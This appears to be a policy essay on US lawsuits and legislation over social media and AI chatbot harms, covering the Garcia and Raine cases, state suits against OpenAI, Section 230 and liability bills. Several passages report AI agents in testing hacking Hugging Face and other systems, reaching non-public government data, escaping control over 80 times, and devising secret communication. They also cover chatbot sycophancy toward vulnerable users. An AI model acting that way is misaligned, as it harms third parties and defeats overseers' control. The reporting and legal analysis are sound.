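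In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash. The parents claimed that Snapchat's speed filter, which let users display how fast they were moving, encouraged dangerous driving. Their claim concerned the product's design, not anything their sons had posted, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing any messages. The judges did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

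This ruling and Haugen's testimony prompted Matthew Bergman, who had represented asbestos victims for decades, to found the Social Media Victims Law Center later that year. Thousands of families, school districts and states eventually sued the platforms. Courts grouped most of the cases before one state judge in Los Angeles and one federal judge in Oakland. Neither judge accepted the whole theory. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge rejected the strict product liability claims but let the families sue for negligence. The Oakland judge ruled feature by feature, allowing claims about weak parental controls but not about recommendation algorithms.

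The first verdicts came in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Bergman's firm helped represent her. The same week, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a child protection case that eventually brought the state $942 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*.

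The states' joint case went to trial in Oakland that August. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, knew the risks and hid them, and had illegally collected data from children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director turned whistleblower, testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. The states' lawyers then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a safety feature he had publicly promoted. An internal document showed that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

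Meta settled in the second week while still denying the allegations. It will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and change its apps, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide the number of likes on minors' posts, offer young users a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm, and give an independent auditor broad access to its information. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the details and approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

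Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the money was "hardly a body blow". Seventeen billion dollars over ten years is $1.7 billion a year, or about ten days of profit at Meta's latest quarterly rate. The changes to the apps matter more to the campaigners. Engstrom thought legislators would have struggled to obtain some of them, and Congress has failed for almost five years to pass KOSA.

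The settlement also deals with the competition between platforms that Harris complained about. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit on Meta's apps will fall to one hour and Meta will pay more.

### What *Garcia* decided

Megan Garcia's case was the first important test of the theory on a chatbot. She sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell died. Her lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation. They argued that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and released them to children without proper age checks. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying technology.

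In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, which may be the most important part of the ruling for frontier developers. A company that supplies a model for another company's companion app may have no duties under SB 1119, but a family could still sue it on this reasoning.

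The judge's ruling on free speech was provisional, though campaigners sometimes present it as firmer. She said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could raise the argument again with more evidence. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

Garcia's case never reached a jury because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families avoided years of appeals, but no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges do not have to follow it.

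### *Raine* and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, with Tech Justice Law among their lawyers. They claimed that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn families, and that the company was negligent. According to the Raines, OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch its GPT-4o model before Google's next release.

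A safer design is easy to describe, which helps the Raines. They say that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet ChatGPT kept talking to him. OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end such conversations. Critics can reply that ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager may also do harm, and a jury would have to weigh that danger against the danger of continuing.

In November 2025 Tech Justice Law and Bergman's firm filed seven more suits in California over suicides and delusions. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert emergency contacts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The next month the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the son who killed her. Her case goes further than *Garcia*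 and *Raine* because she was not the user.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more in October 2026. The state has brought many of these cases together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the same kind of proceeding used for the social media cases in Los Angeles. One judge decides the legal questions that the cases share, and lawyers usually try a few cases first to find out what juries think. OpenAI can argue each shared question once instead of in every courtroom, but if it loses the early trials, it will be under pressure to settle the rest.

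### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes. They share outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reported that Kris Kobach of Kansas compared the effort to the states' cases over tobacco and opioids.

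Iowa had been preparing since April, when Steven Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, asked for approval to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee to investigate OpenAI. This arrangement lets a small office take on a rich company, but lawyers paid out of the winnings may care more about money than about changes to a product.

Most of the states' allegations against OpenAI resemble those made against Meta. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix list the states' evidence, which includes the age ratings of 12 and 13 that OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create dependence. Mayes calls the chatbot "uniquely sycophantic" and argues that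 OpenAI concealed this to maximise the time people spend on it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. As with Meta, some of the states accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

These are mainly claims about deception. A state must prove that OpenAI misled consumers, but it doesn't have to prove, as the Raines do, that ChatGPT's design caused a particular death. Several states also bring public nuisance claims, which are an old way to sue over conduct that endangers the community. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they want to recover the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm.

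The states have less evidence of concealment against OpenAI than they had against Meta, where they had the company's internal research and a former director to explain it. Their claims against OpenAI rely heavily on private lawsuits, public statements by whistleblowers and the company's own reports. The states may find more evidence when OpenAI has to hand over its files.

Rogue agents have no counterpart in the Meta case. Kobach describes OpenAI's agents hacking other companies, devising secret ways to communicate, and writing themselves instructions that they no longer answered to "corporations or governments". Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes another passage warning of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

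An agent's break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into a consumer protection case. Nobody in Kansas lost money because of it, and a parent choosing a homework helper probably wasn't thinking about OpenAI's research systems. The states have to argue that the company marketed itself as careful and trustworthy, and that people relied on this.

Iowa avoids part of the difficulty by bringing a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A judge who thinks the hacking had nothing to do with ChatGPT's customers could exclude it from the deception claims and still consider whether the tests themselves were unlawful. The count follows from a letter the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent to OpenAI in early August on behalf of a group of states. The states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. They told the company to preserve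 its records, not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop the tests until it could show it was able to run them responsibly.

Some of the states now want a court to order what the letter requested. Arkansas has asked for an order halting OpenAI's testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Another proposed order would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No one yet knows how to ensure that, so the order might amount to a ban. A county judge in Arkansas may also be reluctant to decide how a San Francisco lab should test its models.

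### California sues over the tests alone

Other suits came before and after the October suits. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Two of its ten claims were for product liability, according to Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Texas sued in late October under its law against deceptive trade practices. On 17 November Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe for children, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

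| Filed in 2026 | State | Main subject | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | Harm to ChatGPT's users and others | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, nuisance |
| 14 October | Eight states | Harm to users, with rogue agents added | Consumer protection, nuisance |
| October | Texas | Harm to users | Deceptive trade practices |
| 16 November | California | Unsafe testing of agents | Unfair competition, nuisance |
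| 17 November | Oregon | Harm to teenagers | Unlawful trade practices |

Of these suits, California's case against OpenAI applies most directly to frontier AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, let its agents enter other people's systems without permission, and became a public nuisance. He rejects talk of science fiction and calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were cyberattacks, but in one incident Bonta describes, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

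CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Other labs have disclosed similar incidents. Courts don't excuse a dangerous practice just because it is common in an industry, though the disclosures may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. OpenAI's better point is that it published detailed reports on the attack. Bonta can now use those reports against it, which may lead companies to publish less about future incidents.

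Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a separate privacy case, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the law nearly 43.9 million times, with a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The judge cut the resulting $219.5 billion to $25 billion, and Meta is appealing. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, which could matter far more than the penalties.

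A public interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the attack in September, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The First Amendment protects books and songs even when following them harms someone. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using an encyclopedia. The court said product liability law covers a physical book but not the ideas in it. It distinguished the book from navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

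ChatGPT can explain a poem, and it can also tell a user which drugs are safe to mix. Companies argue that both kinds of answer are protected speech, and that if courts hold developers liable for bad answers, developers will make their models refuse to discuss difficult subjects at all. Senator Rand Paul made a similar argument about the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over product decisions, and that requiring a chatbot to check ages or to stop after repeated messages about suicide does not favour any opinion. This argument is convincing for age checks and parental alerts but weaker for sycophancy, because flattery consists of words. A judge who ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable would be regulating what it tells people. Snapchat's speed filter was much easier to separate from its users' messages.

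The states are in a stronger position, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. OpenAI can argue that a promise to take safety seriously is too vague to be false, but Bonta also relies on more specific assurances, such as OpenAI's claim that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight. The First Amendment defence is weakest for AI agents, because breaking into a server is not speech, whether a person or a program does it.

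### Proving the cause

Companies also argue that something else caused the harm. In the Los Angeles trial, Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficult family life. The jurors decided that the companies' negligence had been a substantial factor in the harm. They did not have to find that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one.

OpenAI made a similar argument in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It said that Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can relieve others of responsibility. The families reply that the company could foresee suicide because it was the danger a safer design was meant to prevent. They can also show a jury every message, including any in which ChatGPT discouraged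 a teenager from telling his parents. Lawyers could not point to a comparable sentence in an Instagram feed.

Causation is hardest to prove for gradual harms, such as the loss of critical thinking skills that several states mention. It was unusually easy to trace for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI has records of what the agents did. It might be much harder to trace in a larger disaster. For example, if criminals used three companies' models to attack a power grid, the victims might never be able to prove which model the attack had depended on.

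### When the harm is larger than the company

A lawsuit prevents harm only if the company expects it to cost more than taking care would. Suppose that a company has assets A, and that there is a probability p that its product will cause a loss L. Leaving aside punitive damages and penalties, the most it can expect to pay is

p × min(L, A),

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two amounts. The real figure will usually be lower, because some victims never sue and others lose.

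A hypothetical company with $500 billion could cover all of a $20 million loss caused by its chatbot, but only 5 percent of a $10 trillion loss from a catastrophe caused by one of its models.

The difference affects what precautions the company takes. If the $10 trillion catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $10 billion, and a $2 billion safety measure that removes the danger is clearly worth buying. But the company would expect to pay only $500 million in damages, so if liability were its only concern, it would save money by taking the risk. Making the catastrophe half as bad would not reduce what it pays either, because $5 trillion would also bankrupt it.

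The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Liability is therefore a good way to make companies careful about the harms in *Garcia* and *Raine*, but not about the worst harms from frontier AI. Executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but Coxon feared that competition would push them to cut corners.

One remedy is to require AI developers to carry insurance for more than their assets are worth. An insurer that expected to pay claims would inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for reckless testing. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the scheme covers only about $16 billion. No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, and none has enough experience with AI disasters to price the risk reliably. Insurance would help most with losses somewhat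 larger than a company's assets.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants companies to pay before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed large punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that reveal a company was risking something much worse. In the example above, the company avoids paying for $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm. If the same carelessness had a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss first, damages of $95 billion for the near miss would raise the company's expected payment by the missing $9.5 billion, and the company could afford them.

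The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event Weil had in mind, but it shows how hard his proposal would be to apply. Judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and a few stolen code repositories would not justify much compensation. Legislators would probably have to change the law. For now, civil penalties like those Bonta wants come closest to Weil's idea, since the state can collect them without proving a large loss. But their size depends on how many times a company broke the law, not on how much danger it created.

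The requests for court orders to halt unsafe tests could do more against catastrophic risk than any of the claims for money, because such orders do not depend on a company's assets. A regulator could do this better than a judge, because it can employ experts and set rules for every developer before anything goes wrong.

The attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa have reached the same conclusion, and on 24 September 2026 they asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. One news report gave the number as 23 states, but its list of signatories has 24. The signatories wrote that they were trying to hold frontier labs accountable under existing state laws, but that the country urgently needed federal oversight to prevent disasters, according to Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*.

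The attorneys general of almost half the states asked Congress for measures that go far beyond consumer protection. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of incidents with public findings, and safety decisions by experienced leaders free from the pressure to maximise profit. The attorneys general also wanted countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence. Tristan Harris had been making much the same case since 2023.

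Arizona was the only signatory among the eight states that sued OpenAI three weeks later. Kobach said when the suits were announced that it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 AI bills but committees had voted on few of them. The signatories were also relying partly on state law. They asked Congress to leave state laws in force, and within two months California and Oregon had sued OpenAI under theirs.

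## Section 230 and the campaign to keep AI outside it

Section 230 defeated many lawsuits against social media companies, but it has played little part in the suits against AI developers. To keep it that way, campaigners began asking Congress in 2023 to rule out the defence for AI. By 2026 they were also citing the 1996 law as a warning against giving AI companies any new protection.

### Who provided the information?

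The central clause of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (U.S. Congress, 1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The person who wrote a defamatory post remains liable for it. The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same words, and a company that helped create them loses its protection even if it was not the main author.

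To decide whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answer, a judge would first ask whether the lawsuit treats the company as a publisher or speaker. If it does, the judge would ask who provided the information and whether the company contributed to what makes it unlawful.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the last point with a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com. The site gave people a blank box to describe the roommate they wanted, and the court protected the site from claims about what they wrote. The site had also designed search tools that limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children. The court did not protect it from claims about those tools, because the site itself had contributed to the alleged discrimination.

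### A quotation, some advice and a break-in

If a chatbot repeats, word for word, a sentence from a web page that falsely calls a builder a thief, Section 230 would probably protect the company that runs the chatbot, because someone else wrote the sentence. A federal appeals court protected Google in a similar case, when a search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google's software had made only small changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces.

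The protection weakens when the chatbot summarises. One man alleged that Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Even if every fact came from a real web page, Bing's software had put them together. A Munich court considered the same problem in 2026, after Google's AI summaries linked two publishers to scams when the source pages had not. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability* section. German courts don't apply Section 230, but an American judge could reason similarly.

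If a teenager tells a chatbot that he wants to die and it generates a reply that encourages him, neither he nor the strangers who wrote the training text wrote that reply. The company chose the training data, adjusted the model and put it on sale, so it seems responsible for the reply at least "in part".

The law's two authors, Democratic senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and former Republican congressman Christopher Cox, wrote in *The authors of Section 230* (2023) that it protects nobody who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT do so by definition. Cox also said in 2023 that when people challenge something ChatGPT has created as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Judges don't have to follow what legislators say about a law decades later, but Cox was a director of NetChoice, a trade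 association for technology companies, so he had little reason to exaggerate their liability.

Jess Miers, a lawyer who studies internet speech, disagreed with them in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). People who take this view point out that ChatGPT produces text only when prompted, by predicting likely words from text other people wrote. Two trial courts had protected search engines that automatically suggested defamatory search terms, because the suggestions only showed what other users and websites had connected with a person's name. But a chatbot can also invent a crime that nobody has connected with that person.

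Miers has since changed her mind. By 2026 she was a law professor at the University of Akron, and she told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators. She still thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. This is the best remaining argument for some protection, but the words "in part" make it difficult to fit into Section 230. Miers expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity.

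A break-in by an AI agent is the easiest of these cases. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack, it would accuse the company of intrusion or careless testing, not of publishing anything. Section 230 would not apply because the harm came from running code, even if the agents had copied that code from somebody's web page. Section 230 also does not limit federal criminal prosecutions, including those for hacking.

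Senator Hawley could therefore propose new penalties for AI agents without changing Section 230. In September 2026 he announced a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of committing crimes and did not build reasonable safeguards.

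### How courts treat AI on social media

By August 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reviewed the cases, no American court had decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words. Judges had ruled on social media companies that used AI to handle other people's posts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in northern California let X keep its protection when it moderated posts with AI. The same court was more doubtful about AI that improves or rewrites advertisements in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). Software that rewrites an advertisement may add the claim that deceives people, whereas removing a post does not change what its author said. In both Meta cases, the court treated how much Meta had contributed as a question of fact, so companies cannot count on ending such suits early.

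*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) could do more damage to an AI company's defence. A ten-year-old girl died trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, after TikTok's software recommended a video of it to her. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a 2019 case about Facebook's recommendations of Hamas content. If other judges follow *Anderson*, AI companies will struggle to argue that generating text is less their own expression than recommending a video.

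The ruling also puts the industry's two main defences in conflict. A company that claims First Amendment protection for a chatbot's answers as its own speech can hardly also claim Section 230 immunity on the ground that someone else provided them. It can partly avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did in Garcia's case.

Reformers have a similar difficulty. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told one senator at a March 2026 hearing that ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech, and told another that AI output should not count as speech at all (Lima-Strong 2026, in *Transcript*). Either position would defeat a Section 230 defence, but treating the answers as the company's own speech would strengthen the companies' First Amendment defence.

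In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under the law may therefore have to go to trial before it can appeal. Mike Masnick, a prominent defender of the law, argued in Techdirt's *section 230* posts that the court had removed the law's main benefit, which was ending bad cases quickly.

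### Why AI companies rarely invoke the law

According to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), no AI developer had seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text by April 2026. OpenAI had an obvious chance to do so when a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. It won under ordinary defamation law instead, arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the answer as a statement of fact.

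Gabrielle Tran thinks companies avoid the defence because more than one case is at stake. If a judge decided that a chatbot's answers were not speech, companies might lose their First Amendment protection along with Section 230. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on Garcia's case, gave a simpler explanation to Nolan (2025) in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*. He said Character.AI's decision not to use the defence was a kind of admission that it probably would not work.

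Sam Altman had made a similar admission on Kara Swisher's podcast in early 2023, and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, reminded him of it at the hearing that May. Marcus reproduces the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. The two explanations are compatible, since companies have most reason to avoid testing a defence when they expect it to fail. But they have not given up the defence, and a company facing a ruinous verdict might still try it.

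### The bill that covered too much

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023, a month after Altman's hearing. The bill would have removed Section 230 immunity for any claim involving the "use or provision" of generative AI by an online service. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. He described a man who had killed himself after a chatbot asked why he hadn't done it sooner, and said parents should be able to sue AI companies on the same terms as any other company.

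Ted Cruz objected that no committee had examined the bill, and he did not want to let trial lawyers sue every AI company while the United States was competing with China. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times as much as into Chinese ones. He told Hawley that he wanted a more targeted approach. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* noted that Cruz was willing to use lawsuits against social media companies.

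The critics' better objection was that the word "use" made the bill too broad. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined industry groups in a letter against it. Websites already used AI to recommend and moderate posts, and the signatories warned that almost any site could become liable for what its users wrote. A small forum that used AI to translate a defamatory comment might lose its protection for that comment. The Congressional Research Service also read the bill as covering far more than chatbot makers. Hawley and Blumenthal could have avoided the problem by limiting the bill to what a company's own model generates.

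### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley tried a different approach with Durbin in September 2025. Their U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) works around Section 230 instead of amending it. It treats an AI system as a product and would let people sue its developer in federal court on four grounds:

- The developer did not take reasonable care over the design.
- It did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
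- The system did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer would then be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Harm includes injury, damage to property, financial loss and emotional distress. A business that uses someone else's model would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. The bill would leave stronger state protections in place.

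The definition of "design" covers "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in a system. This partly solves a problem with applying design law to frontier models, which have some abilities their developers did not choose. A company could not escape liability simply by showing that it never meant its model to be good at hacking.

But the bill suits products better than systems still being tested. In a defective-design case, the victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed when the developer sold or distributed the system. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, not selling them, so Hugging Face might not have been able to use such a law.

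Many of the bill's supporters, including Fairplay, ParentsSOS, Issue One and the Social Media Victims Law Center, came from the social media campaign. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* also quotes Adam Billen of Encode, who said the companies that had taken advantage of Section 230 were now building advanced AI. The bill faces the same January deadline as KOSA.

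### Repeal and its opponents

Section 230 turned 30 on 8 February 2026, and campaigners, legislators and celebrities held events at the Capitol that week to call for changes. Some wanted to end the law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a broad AI bill from Senator Blackburn would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Carson urged Congress to set an end date when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March.

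Most senators at the hearing did not want to go that far. Cruz had once called for full repeal, but he now feared that platforms would censor more to protect themselves from lawsuits. Matthew Bergman brought three bereaved families and told the committee that more children would die if Congress waited for the courts. But he asked for a clarification rather than repeal. He wanted Congress to confirm that the law protects publishing and does not cover a company's product design decisions.

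Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, gave the fullest defence of Section 230. Many of the posts that campaigners object to, including some that promote anorexia, are lawful, and the First Amendment prevents Congress from ordering platforms to remove them or show them to fewer people. Repeal would not change that, but it would expose platforms to suits over posts that might be unlawful, and a platform with billions of posts cannot investigate them all. If a woman accused a powerful man of assault, the platform's safest course would be to delete her post, whether or not it was true.

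Keller also argued that large companies could afford years of lawsuits and small ones could not. Her example was Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube and won its case but went bankrupt in the process. The case was about copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, but it shows how much a lawsuit can cost a small company even when the company wins.

Bergman replied that the First Amendment had protected free expression for 205 years before Section 230 existed. That is true, but as Keller argues, a First Amendment defence can take longer and cost more than one under Section 230. Her side has the stronger case on full repeal, but a much weaker one for protecting chatbots, because holding a company liable for its own model's output does not silence any user. Keller herself told senators that ordinary liability law offers more flexible tools for anything Section 230 does not protect,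 and she gave generative AI output as an example.

The two issues are hardest to separate when one company owns both the model and the platform. Elon Musk's company runs the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok, which can create a fake nude image of a real person and post it there. Carson thought X would claim immunity as the host of the image, but he would not grant that immunity.

### Immunity for a young industry

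In *Learning From Section 230*, Carson called the statute a "meta-law", meaning a law that settles who will govern an industry rather than how. The lesson he drew from its history does not depend on how courts classify a chatbot's answers. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, 16 percent of Americans had access to the internet and Google did not exist. The next year, a federal appeals court interpreted it to protect even a service that knew about a harmful post and left it up. Before the law passed, a distributor that did the same could have been liable.

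After that, the law was very hard to correct. Judges dismissed cases before they could work out what a platform owes its users, and Congress could not agree on a replacement. Its last amendment to Section 230, in 2018, dealt with sex trafficking. The companies the law protected had become some of the richest in the world and could lobby to keep it.

Carson exaggerates when he calls Section 230 "frozen". Courts narrowed it in *Lemmon v. Snap* and *Anderson* without action by Congress, and juries found against Meta in 2026 even though the law's central clause had not changed since 1996. But *Lemmon* came 25 years after the law passed, and frontier AI changes far too quickly for the public to wait that long for a correction.

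Campaigners used this lesson to argue against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. On 4 February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and 28 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They accepted that Section 230 had played an important role in the early internet, but argued that it had also let platforms avoid responsibility for foreseeable harm. They said that broadly overriding state AI laws would repeat the mistake "at a far larger scale".

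The comparison is inexact because Section 230 blocks lawsuits, while a federal law could override California's chatbot rules and still let the Raines sue OpenAI for negligence. Carson replied that the proposals before Congress would also stop states from applying their liability and consumer protection laws to AI, without putting any federal rules in their place. How well the comparison fits therefore depends on what each bill would block and what would replace it.

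The comparison with Section 230 works best for a recommendation in the White House's national AI framework of March 2026. Tran reports that it would stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Section 230 likewise leaves the user liable and protects the company. If a terrorist used a poorly safeguarded model to build a weapon, his victims might be unable to recover anything from the developer under state law, and he would probably have no money to pay them. The recommendation would matter less for loss of control over an AI system, because no user asks for that harm.

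Repealing Section 230 would do little to reduce either danger. An unreleased model publishes nothing, and the law already offers little protection for what a released model writes or does. A new immunity for AI developers could do much more harm, because Congress would grant it before anyone knew what frontier models will be able to do. By the time a disaster showed that the immunity was a mistake, the companies would probably be richer and harder to oppose.

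One argument for some protection is that small developers may not survive even lawsuits they would win. Congress could limit the risk of any immunity by giving it an expiry date. Companies would then have to persuade Congress to renew it, whereas under Section 230 victims have had to persuade Congress to act. Carson would accept preemption only in exchange for real federal rules, which could include safety standards that change with the technology, independent audits and compulsory insurance.

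The February letter cited deepfakes, workplace surveillance and risks to children as reasons to keep state laws, and did not mention catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, signed it anyway, alongside Common Sense Media and foundations named after children who had died.

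## The alliance with AI safety groups over state laws and frontier rules

The Future of Life Institute had already signed a letter alongside bereaved parents in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The parents wanted state laws to protect children from chatbots, while AI safety groups, which try to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, wanted those laws to regulate frontier developers. Congress had done little for either the parents or the safety groups, and the ban threatened the state laws both were seeking.

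### The ten-year ban

House Republicans put the ban, usually called the moratorium, into President Trump's budget bill in May 2025. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing the industry and helping China. At a hearing that month, Sam Altman told Ted Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

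On 21 May Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Encode led 77 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders. They wrote that the ban would give AI companies "no rules, no accountability, and total control", according to Common Sense Media (2025). They cited laws on sexualised companion chatbots, social media algorithms and whistleblowers as examples of those at risk. The House narrowly passed the bill the next day.

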